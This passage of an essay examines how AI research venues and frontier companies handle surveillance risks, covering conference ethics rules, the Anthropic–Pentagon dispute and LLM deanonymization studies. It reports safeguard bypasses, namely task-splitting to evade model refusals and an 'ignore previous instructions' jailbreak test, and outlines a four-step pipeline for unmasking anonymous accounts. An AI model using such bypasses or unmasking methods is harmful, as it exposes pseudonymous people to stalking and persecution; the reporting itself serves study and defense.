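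The statements were mostly short, averaging 169 words, and most authors in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite had spent less than two hours on theirs. Computer vision statements averaged 166 words. Language statements averaged 223, excluding the longest of all, the 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. To see whether authors emphasized benefits over harms, the team counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They call this a crude proxy, since an author who mentions health care probably means it as a benefit even without using a synonym of "positive."

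The word "surveillance" appears 79 times in the statements, compared with 403 for "privacy" and 238 for "medical", so at most 79 papers, or 4 percent, mentioned it by name. This low count suggests that surveillance was not something the whole field felt it had to address, even though 96 teams gave computer vision as their main subject. But 4 percent is not obviously too few, because most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with cameras and some authors probably wrote "tracking" or "monitoring" instead.

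NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year. The 2021 chairs reported that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist on which authors state whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society, alongside items on reproducibility and scientific practice. Ashurst and colleagues point out a drawback of the change. The 2020 statement did not count toward the page limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm took space from the rest of the paper, even though authors received an extra page.

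NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts, and authors can discuss possible harm anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS tells researchers to consult local law before collecting or analyzing bulk surveillance data. It also prohibits using surveillance to predict race, sexuality or other protected characteristics, or to endanger anyone's well-being. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It does not refuse research whose main goal is to track people across a city, though it strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people their right to privacy.

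### What CVPR and ICCV ask

CVPR adapted its 2022 ethics guidelines, and several questions on its submission form, from NeurIPS's 2021 documents. The other computer vision conferences then adapted CVPR's guidelines, so ICCV in 2025 and CVPR in 2026 ask for nearly the same things.

Authors who use data about people need only state that an institutional review board approved it. Without approval, they should explain how they obtained the data and whether the people in it consented, or why consent was impossible. This is a real requirement for anyone who films a new dataset, but for a dataset that somebody else has published, both conferences only encourage authors to check how its creators collected it. CVPR also tells reviewers not to penalize a paper that doesn't discuss this. Most papers on recognizing people use a handful of standard benchmarks, so most of them probably fall under this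 exception.

Springer Nature, which publishes the proceedings of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), also requires the conference's papers on studies with human participants to include a statement that each person gave informed consent. It is unclear whether a passerby filmed for a benchmark counts as a participant.

CVPR invites authors to think about seven kinds of harm from misuse. One is to "develop or extend harmful forms of surveillance", for example by analyzing bulk data to predict immigration status. Under this wording, authors decide which forms are harmful. If the risk is significant, the paper should discuss who might suffer and what could reduce the risk, such as releasing the model only to approved users.

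The CVPR guidelines also recommend swapping a harmful application for another when it is incidental to the method, and give the extreme example of replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification. They add that authors should still note the possible misuse. A team that made the swap but left out the note would produce the kind of paper that Kalluri and colleagues criticize, one that describes a method for classifying birds without mentioning that it could also classify people.

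Enforcement is light. Reviewers can flag a paper, an ethics committee then advises the program chairs, and the chairs expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only "in exceptional circumstances". The CVPR reviewer guidelines for 2026 state that the computer vision community has put less emphasis on negative impact than other AI communities, and describe the aim as raising awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)". Reviewers should count a meaningful discussion of negative impact in a paper's favor, but are not allowed to reject a paper just because it has none. ICCV used the same sentences in 2025.

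A team could submit a new person re-identification method to CVPR, test it on Market-1501, which its creators have not withdrawn, and never mention surveillance. A reviewer could flag the paper, and the author guidelines say that it should discuss any significant risk. But the paper cannot be rejected solely for omitting that discussion or for not saying how the benchmark's creators got their pictures. CVPR also gives authors a reason for such omissions, explaining that most papers present general-purpose methods while ethical concerns are clearer in deployed systems. The rules meant to make authors think about misuse therefore include roughly the general-purpose view.

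### What happens to flagged papers

To find out whether flags change research, somebody has to compare a paper before and after. CVPR keeps all its reviews private. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a general machine learning conference, publishes every submission and review, including those of papers it rejects. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, used this archive to follow flagged papers to their next appearance:

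1. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and looked for reviews in which somebody had ticked the ethics box. This gave 2,498 flagged submissions, about 5 percent. Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.
2. They kept the 1,857 flagged submissions that ICLR had rejected or that authors had withdrawn.
3. They searched an index of scholarly papers for later versions, using surnames and terms from the abstract as well as titles, because authors often rename a paper. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each pair, and ended up with 446 resubmissions.
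4. For each one, they located the ethical concern in the original review, compared the matching parts of the two versions, and recorded what had changed.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Of 446 resubmissions, 76 (17 percent) included changes to the research itself, such as removing identifying details from a dataset or adding a safety evaluation. These were changes to procedures, including consent, oversight and access to the data, or to methods, including the data, models and experiments. Rhetorical changes, such as a new paragraph on limitations or harms or a more modest claim, left the work the same.

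Nishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to reviewers losing their influence over a paper once it is rejected. During the discussion period, reviewers can still raise their scores, so authors have a strong incentive to agree with them. In the complete review histories of 25 cases, the team found that authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, which then disappeared from the resubmitted paper. The next conference appoints new reviewers, who may never learn of the flag and may not notice the problem themselves.

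New reviewers will often miss the ethical concern, to judge by how rarely reviewers agreed. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it. If each reviewer has a one in ten chance of raising it, a new panel of four would miss it about two times in three (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66). An author who drops the promised change would therefore probably not be challenged.

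Some of these authors may never have meant to keep their promises. Others may have promised in good faith, then rewritten the paper for a different conference, whose reviewers wanted more experiments. Nishi and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 papers had a concession removed, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

The team invited 25 researchers for interviews, and three accepted. One said that peer review is "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several of the criticisms as fair, but called the main one a matter of presentation and cut the disputed part. That researcher also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, so the resubmission took real work, even if ethics was not the reason for it. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. These accounts are believable,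 but three people are too few to represent the researchers who wrote the 446 papers.

The 17 percent may overstate the effect of flags, because researchers can change their methods for unrelated reasons. It may also understate the effect, because some flags were mistaken or had already been dealt with. In 6 of the 25 cases the team read closely, the practice the reviewer wanted was already in place. That sample was not random, but if such cases are common, many of the 217 papers without a change did not need one.

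The study also leaves out the papers over which reviewers had the most influence. ICLR apparently accepted the other 641 flagged submissions, and their authors may have made changes while reviewers could still insist on them. At NeurIPS in 2020, two re-identification teams removed their results on DukeMTMC because acceptance depended on it. A study of rejected papers would miss this modest change to the research.

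Flags also cover much more than surveillance. The 25 cases include complaints about fairness, harmful applications, research practice, privacy and security, and Nishi and colleagues do not separate out papers on identifying or tracking people. Their results are good evidence about ethics review in general machine learning, but only suggestive about a re-identification paper at CVPR.

They mainly propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about an earlier flag and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would review the paper without seeing the earlier review. This would close the gap they found if authors are honest. They also suggest an ethics check before the full paper, when a team can still change how it collects data. That would help more, since a team can't go back and ask for consent from people it filmed two years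 ago, but it would be a lot of work for conferences that now receive many thousands of submissions.

### Naming a danger and doing something about it

Authors who name a surveillance use might be more likely to guard against it. Nobody has tested this on computer vision papers, but Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, tested something similar in a field where the danger is more obvious. They audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce language-model agents that attack computer systems on their own. The agents are meant to automate penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their systems with permission, but a criminal could use the same agents without permission.

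Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 percent) mention this dual use. Only 8 (15 percent) report a concrete measure against it. Happe and Cito counted a measure as concrete if the researchers told the affected companies about a weakness, restricted access to the agent for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to this kind of attacker. Including general security advice raises the share to 33 percent.

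In 91 percent of the papers, the text describes precautions for the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated network. These precautions protect the laboratory but not people later attacked with the published code. Nine papers describe bypassing a commercial model's safety restrictions, and none mentions telling the company that made the model.

Among papers that mention dual use, 52 percent offer defenders at least general advice, compared with 9 percent of other papers. Only 23 percent of the papers that mention dual use report concrete measures, compared with 4 percent of the others, and that gap could be due to chance in a sample this small. Even if the gap is real, mentioning dual use may not be the cause, since a careful team is likely both to mention it and to take concrete measures.

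Half the teams released their code or the instructions they gave the model, and those teams were more likely to mention dual use than the teams that released neither (70 percent against 44 percent). Perhaps people who share their work also think harder about it. Writing a paragraph about dual use may also make a release feel responsible, in which case the paragraph has the opposite effect from the one conferences hope for.

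Happe and Cito acknowledge that teams may have acted without saying so in their papers. Another 43 percent of the teams say nothing about releasing code, and some may have withheld it on purpose. The most generous reading is to treat all of them as cautious, count general advice, and assume that anyone who protected the laboratory also understood the wider danger. On that reading, 96 percent of the papers recognize the risk and 70 percent do something about it.

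Most of these papers predate the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences, all of which can reject papers that don't comply. One of the six, USENIX Security, requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks they have left unmitigated. Happe and Cito still expect the gap to persist, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might be harmed. Impact statements in re-identification papers suggest they are right, since these statements tend to recommend safeguards for other people to adopt.

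### Computer security as a comparison

Computer security has had its own ethical guidance for more than a decade in the Menlo Report, which applies the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Security researchers also have a well-known duty to tell a product's maker about a flaw they find before making it public.

Conferences strengthened ethics review by setting up their own committees after a scandal over a study of Linux, the free operating system. Researchers had tried to slip flawed code into Linux to see whether its volunteer developers would notice, without asking for their consent. A leading conference accepted the paper, and the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Reviewers had advised them to consult their university's review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The boards that approved filming students at Duke and Colorado had shown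 much the same weakness.

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four top security conferences published in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them (73 percent). At NeurIPS in 2020, 90 percent of teams wrote a statement, but NeurIPS required one, whereas the security conferences in 2024 only recommended discussing ethics where relevant. Most of the papers without a discussion of ethics offered theory, proofs, better designs or methods for finding flaws, and did not report on specific flaws or human subjects.

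Authors who discuss ethics cover some topics more often than others. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 covered ethical considerations and 64 described informed consent. Across the whole set, 257 papers mentioned disclosing flaws to the companies or developers responsible, while 159 weighed harms against benefits. So the norm is stronger when authors have a specific task to do for a specific person or company than when they would have to argue that the work should exist at all. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that the 24 researchers they interviewed wanted to do ethical research but did not agree on how to decide what that meant.

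Computer vision could copy the consent part, and has begun to for new datasets, but it has no obvious equivalent of disclosure. A researcher who finds a better way to recognize people by their walk has no faulty product to report, and the method could affect anyone who walks. The nearest equivalent would be to publish a countermeasure with the method, or to publish a version that cannot search for people. CVPR expects authors to supply defenses when they publish attacks on AI systems, but for surveillance it only suggests possible mitigations.

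### The case for deterrence

All these studies examine existing papers, but a defender of ethics review can answer that it works mainly by preventing others from being written. A student who expects trouble may choose another topic, or a professor may call the review board before anyone sets up a camera. If review seems to have little effect on published papers, it may be ineffective, or it may have already prevented objectionable work. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that their own data cannot include research abandoned for ethical reasons.

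The ICLR study could have missed a large effect of this kind. Nishi and colleagues traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers and acknowledge that they may have missed projects that authors gave up because of a flag. If flags had stopped all 1,411 untraced projects, they would have changed or stopped 80 percent of the research. If flags had neither changed nor stopped any of them, the figure would be 4 percent. The true figure is surely much closer to 4 percent, because authors abandon rejected papers for many reasons. Also, 44 percent of the flags come from the 2026 conference, whose authors had only months to publish again.

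There is some evidence of deterrence in computer vision. At least one re-identification team avoided DukeMTMC-ReID for ethical reasons, which weakened its comparison with rival methods. Sony's consensual benchmark also suggests that criticism can change how people collect data. But deterrence depends on how likely and how severe a penalty is, and neither seems high. Nishi and colleagues report that the 2021 NeurIPS ethics review ended in several conditional acceptances and one rejection. About a quarter of the papers flagged at ICLR were accepted. Authors also face little risk of embarrassment. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), the conference does not publicly label flagged submissions, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects people from unfair accusations, but it also means that a flag does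 little harm to their reputation.

The rules can also deter only what they forbid. They are fairly clear about filming people without approval and using withdrawn datasets, so they probably deter these practices best. They are much vaguer about developing better methods for tracking people. A team that uses a permitted benchmark and includes a paragraph about privacy has little reason to expect trouble at CVPR.

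Part of this can be tested with public records. If flags make researchers give up, rejected papers with a flag should reappear less often than unflagged ones with similar scores. Nishi and colleagues searched only for the flagged papers, so they did not make this comparison.

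## What the record predicts about the framing of dual-use AI

Conference rules do not bind companies that announce products. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, decide for themselves how to describe what a model can do, and their models have many more uses than a pedestrian detector. Computer vision researchers may have stopped mentioning surveillance for general reasons, such as the rewards for generality and the lack of anyone responsible for later uses. If so, these companies and the academics who study their models should have similar habits. That suggests five predictions:

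1. Companies announce capabilities in generic task words. A researcher with a general method appeals to more readers and has no single use to defend, and a company with a general model is in much the same position. An announcement that names a dangerous use as plainly as the task would count against this.
2. Companies deal with surveillance in their usage policies, the rules for customers, and not in tests of what a model can do. Computer vision conferences similarly ask authors to discuss misuse but seldom ask anyone to measure it. Contrary evidence would be a published test of how well a model identifies, locates or profiles people, with consequences for its release.
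3. Companies speak of surveillance when the user is a foreign adversary and of security when the user is a customer. People see the purpose of a rival's work more easily than their own, and naming it in a customer's work could end the sale. A company that publicly applied the word to its own government's plans would refute this.
4. Companies reword a pledge before they change what they do. Words are cheap to change, which is probably why flagged papers that reappeared after ICLR had new wording twice as often as new research. The prediction fails if a company keeps a costly pledge intact.
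5. Academics name the harm and release the method anyway. Some re-identification papers with impact statements did this, and so did a good share of the papers on AI agents that attack computers. Authors who withhold their code or data would count against it.

Predictions written after most of the events deserve less credit for a success than forecasts would, but a failure counts just as much.

### Describing what a model can do

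Older video analysis software recognized only what its makers had trained it on. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, can look for almost anything a user describes in a sentence. Jay Stanley, who works on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects this to make camera surveillance more capable, cheaper and easier to use (*Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, 2025). At the prices he gives, Google's Gemini could analyze an hour of video for about ten cents, or a year of continuous video from one camera for less than $900. A user could ask for an alert if the dog jumps on the couch or, in Stanley's more troubling example, if a Black man enters the neighborhood. The technology still makes mistakes. When the trade publication IPVM tested one security company's product, some results were very impressive and others very bad.

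Stanley quotes two people in the industry on this change. The chief executive of Ambient.ai, which sells security analytics, called it the most significant advance in the history of video analytics. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google DeepMind, predicted that start-ups would go after industries that now use "domain-specific vision models". An outsider could tell from the first remark that the technology is for watching people, but not from the second. Kilpatrick's remark is still accurate, because those industries presumably include farms and factories as well as security firms. When models are this general, a company can describe its product honestly in generic words without mentioning the use that critics worry about.

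OpenAI's launch of its o3 model in April 2025 fits the prediction too. The company presented o3 as able to reason with images, for example by zooming in or rotating them, and users soon found it was good at working out where a photo was taken. When reporters asked about this, OpenAI mentioned accessibility, research and emergency response, and pointed to its safeguards against identifying private individuals. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a study in which o3 located privacy-sensitive photos far more accurately than people without special training.

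Companies describe some other dangerous abilities very differently. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company decides what is too dangerous to release, pairs each ability with its danger. For example, skill in biology can lead to cures and can also make it easier to build a biological weapon.

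This contradicts the first prediction as a claim about dual-use AI in general. It leaves a narrower claim about watching people, which two examples do little to support.

Companies may be more open about cyberattacks than about surveillance because the potential victims of cyberattacks include their own customers, who want to know when their software is at risk and may pay for help defending it. Warning the public about a powerful cyber model also advertises the model. People tracked by camera are usually not customers of anyone involved.

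### Where surveillance sits in the safety frameworks

The three largest American AI laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each publish a framework that lists the abilities they measure and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1. OpenAI (2026) has also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

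| Document | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offense; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
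| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |

Surveillance does not appear in any of these rows or among the five other areas that OpenAI studies but does not yet track, such as nuclear threats and a model's ability to copy itself.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, and surveillance comes closer to meeting them than its absence from the tracked risks suggests. For example, a government could unmask anonymous accounts to find dissidents.

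1. The harm must be plausible, and there is an obvious path from unmasking a dissident to arresting one.
2. It must be measurable. Researchers have measured how often models unmask people, as described below.
3. It must be severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. It must be net new, meaning that nobody could previously do it at that scale or cost. A human investigator can unmask one person in hours, but not ten thousand people for a few dollars each.
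5. It must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Nobody can make a secret police force forget a name.

The third criterion is the obstacle because mass surveillance does most of its harm by frightening people and making later arrests easier, and neither produces a death toll that a company could forecast. OpenAI sensibly sets a high bar to keep attention on the worst dangers. Anthropic's similar bar covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. Watching all its citizens might make a government's rule more stable, so mass surveillance would fit the "destabilization" part of that definition badly.

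Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests that a regulator could get companies to assess surveillance in these documents by putting it on a list of risks. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for models, its bans on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Thirteen months later, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in its Governance Framework, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind. However, the two terms may not cover the same things, and persuasion has not returned to the Preparedness Framework.

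Companies do run some tests of whether their models can or will identify people. In 2023, OpenAI tested how well its first GPT-4 model that accepted images recognized faces, using several datasets, including CelebA. It then trained the model to refuse and reported a refusal rate above 98 percent. The system card, or safety testing report, that OpenAI published with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 also includes a test of whether the models refuse to identify a person in a picture.

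The second prediction has clearer support than any of the others. A refusal test measures whether a model follows the company's policy, while a capability test measures what the model could do for someone who got around that policy. For the areas in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out how much help a determined attacker could get, and it withholds release if safeguards fall short. The company attaches no such consequence to a model's ability to recognize or locate people.

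### Adversaries and customers

OpenAI regularly reports on accounts it has banned. In February 2025 it described a group, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The operators claimed the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI called these tools surveillance, and few people would disagree.

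The first half of the third prediction therefore holds. Testing the second half requires a case in which the customer is the company's own government. A bitter one arose in 2026 and involved the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security agencies. It kept contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days.

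On February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses of AI that Anthropic would not support. The first was mass domestic surveillance, and the second was fully autonomous weapons, for which he considered current AI too unreliable. On surveillance, he argued that the government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

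Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on X that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026). Ten days earlier, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) had noted that the law on mass surveillance did not anticipate AI, and that the Pentagon could already collect information ranging from social media posts to concealed-carry permits.

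Both sides thus rejected mass surveillance but could not agree on a contract, partly because they seem to have meant different things by the term. If surveillance means what the law restricts, then buying records on the open market does not count, and a promise of lawful use is enough. Amodei's meaning is closer to the broad sense used in surveillance studies, though limited to large-scale surveillance of Americans.

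OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on February 27. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists mass domestic surveillance among three red lines. In it, OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The contract allowed all lawful purposes but barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders. OpenAI argued that the red lines would hold because the models would run only in the cloud, under safety software that it controls, with its own staff involved.

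Critics were unconvinced. The Intercept (2026) said readers should not expect any proof. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the deal prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* found it perplexing that OpenAI's deal included two limits that had caused another company's negotiations to fail.

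On March 2 OpenAI added language saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban also covers tracking them with personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's example. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the changes.

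The new clause improves on the old one because it covers something that is legal. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument, since an analyst who comes across Americans' messages while searching foreigners' messages has not intentionally spied on Americans.

Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and the department soon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation 2–1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic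 has since asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

Two uses of the word "surveillance" contradict the third prediction as worded. Amodei used it to describe what a paying customer might do, and OpenAI put it in a contract.

This frankness has a limit. In the same statement, Amodei supports the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and lists intelligence analysis among the things the department already does with Claude. OpenAI's clauses protect "U.S. persons and nationals". Intelligence agencies also read the messages and follow the movements of people abroad, but neither company calls that surveillance when the United States does it. A more accurate rule is that companies use the word when the person watched is American or the watcher is a rival. That rule is based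 on the same few cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on a new one, such as a sale to the police of an allied country.

### Rewording and practice

After employees protested in 2018 against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out some uses. It replaced those principles on February 4, 2025. The old promise on surveillance covered only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) quotes it, and Google would have decided which systems those were. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) omits this limit from its headline, while EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) more carefully describes a promise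 about "certain surveillance systems".

The new principles commit Google to due diligence to align its work with "user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles" of law and human rights. NYU Stern calls this reference to human rights almost meaningless. The commitment is harder to break than a ban on particular products, because due diligence is only a process.

It is less clear whether Google's practice changed afterwards. Google had had a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract since December 2022, so it was back in military business more than two years before it changed the text. Its Gemini models reached Defense Department staff through an internal platform in December 2025, ten months after the change. The contract counts against the prediction and the Gemini rollout supports it, but neither shows whether anybody has used Google's AI for surveillance that the old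 principles would have forbidden.

OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In June 2025, the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

The best match to the prediction is a change in Anthropic's safety policy, which is unrelated to surveillance. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It explains that if one company paused while less careful companies continued, the world might be less safe, and adds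 that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic changed the pledge before it needed to. It is hard to fault a company for announcing such a change in advance, since the alternative is to break the promise and explain later, but the announcement gives outsiders a reason to read changes in wording closely.

Anthropic did the opposite on surveillance in the same week. It kept its ban while the department threatened to cancel its contract, and Defense News reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. OpenAI made its wording stricter after making its deal, though under pressure from critics.

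The fourth prediction is undecided. Two companies loosened general promises and later worked with the military, but the only pledge specifically about surveillance that came under heavy pressure survived.

### Research on unmasking and locating people

Academics face none of these commercial pressures. Their closest equivalent to person re-identification is a recent line of work on linking anonymous online accounts to real names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how well large language models do this. Most of the team works at ETH Zurich, and one member, an adviser on the research, is at Anthropic.

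The first experiment involved 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers such as names and web addresses, then gave an AI agent a search engine and a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), and about nine out of ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

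Anthropic released partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and judged that it correctly named nine and wrongly named two. The agent's instructions were simple and needed no trick to get past a model's safeguards, whereas an earlier researcher had split the task into innocent-looking pieces to do so. Both studies included people who had never linked their accounts to their names.

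The second set of experiments replaced the agent with four steps that work on larger collections:

1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and writes a summary of clues, such as job, city, hobbies and habits of spelling.
2. Search. The system turns each summary into an embedding and finds the nearest candidates.
3. Reason. A stronger model compares the best candidates with the clues and picks one.
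4. Calibrate. The model rates its confidence, and the system stays silent when the rating is low.

The search step works on the same principle as re-identification software, but the reasoning step adds most of the accuracy. At a threshold where 99 percent of its answers were correct, the system linked 4.4 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles by search alone and 45.1 percent with reasoning. An older method, adapted from one that had identified people in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings, linked 0.1 percent. On Reddit, the system linked only 2.8 percent of users across movie forums at the same threshold.

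These numbers assume that every person in the search has a match somewhere in the collection, which is seldom true outside a test. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the general case:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. TPR is how often the system finds a match that exists, FMR is how often it names the wrong person when a match exists, and FPIR is how often it names somebody when there is no match. Suppose one anonymous account in a thousand has a match, and the system finds 45 percent of the matches but also names somebody for 1 percent of the accounts without one. Then only about 4 percent of the names it gives would be right. For the same reason, most alarms are false when cameras scan crowds for a few wanted people.

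Lermen and colleagues find that an attacker can avoid the problem with a stricter threshold. They estimate that the system would still find 9 percent of the matches, with nine in ten answers correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The method could be that good, but their data cannot establish it. To reach that precision, the system could name somebody wrongly for no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the team tested only 5,000 such people. The system must have made no such errors among them at that threshold, but this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of its answers would be right.

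The team acknowledges other biases, mainly that people who link their accounts probably care less about anonymity than people who hide their identities. They also suggest, based on what they call a coarse extrapolation, that the system would find 35 percent of matches among a million candidates.

They state directly that governments could unmask dissidents, journalists and activists, companies could connect forum posts to customer profiles, and criminals could prepare personalized scams. They list stalking and the silencing of free speech among the harms. They present their work as the study of a threat, unlike the re-identification papers that put surveillance in an appendix.

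They also held back more than those papers did. They did not release the agent, its exact instructions, the code for the four steps or the processed profiles, and they avoided testing on anyone in the two forums who was truly anonymous. The university's ethics board approved the study. They mention several earlier studies of this kind whose code was also withheld, so the restraint seems to be a habit among privacy researchers.

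One can object that the paper releases the method even without the code, because it describes the four steps in enough detail for a competent programmer to rebuild them with ordinary commercial models. The team answers that anybody moderately skilled could already do this, and that people who rely on pseudonyms need to know that it is possible. The second point is stronger, because if the method were as obvious as the first implies, withholding the code would protect hardly anyone.

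Work on identifying where photos were taken is more varied. Computer vision conferences have long published such work, including PlaNet, a neural network presented at the 2016 European conference and cited in *Where or Who?* (2026). That paper is about a flaw in how researchers rank these systems, and it also cites recent work on doxing and location privacy. Several new papers are about defense, including *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a way to make it harder for models to work out a location from a picture.

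*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) aims to get a model to choose how precisely to say where a photo was taken. A model might give only the country for a photo of somebody's home but name the exact spot for a famous monument. The researchers ask where a photo was taken and press for more detail if the answer is vague. In a harsher test, they tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and show it a second image, taken from a known technique for getting past safeguards. The paper prints these malicious instructions in full. They are a few sentences that anybody could write, and other researchers need them to repeat the test.

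The study of o3's ability to locate privacy-sensitive photos went further in developing an attack. It introduced GEOMINER, a framework that simulates an adversary by supplying contextual clues to improve a model's guesses, and also explored defenses.

These papers support the first half of the fifth prediction, since they name privacy as the problem, often in the title. They don't support the second half, since the most detailed paper withheld its code and data, and the steering paper published only what was needed to test a defense. The prediction is still undecided, because a few papers by privacy researchers cannot represent everyone who works on profiling, and engineers who build profiling systems for clients may publish nothing.

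### What is different about frontier AI

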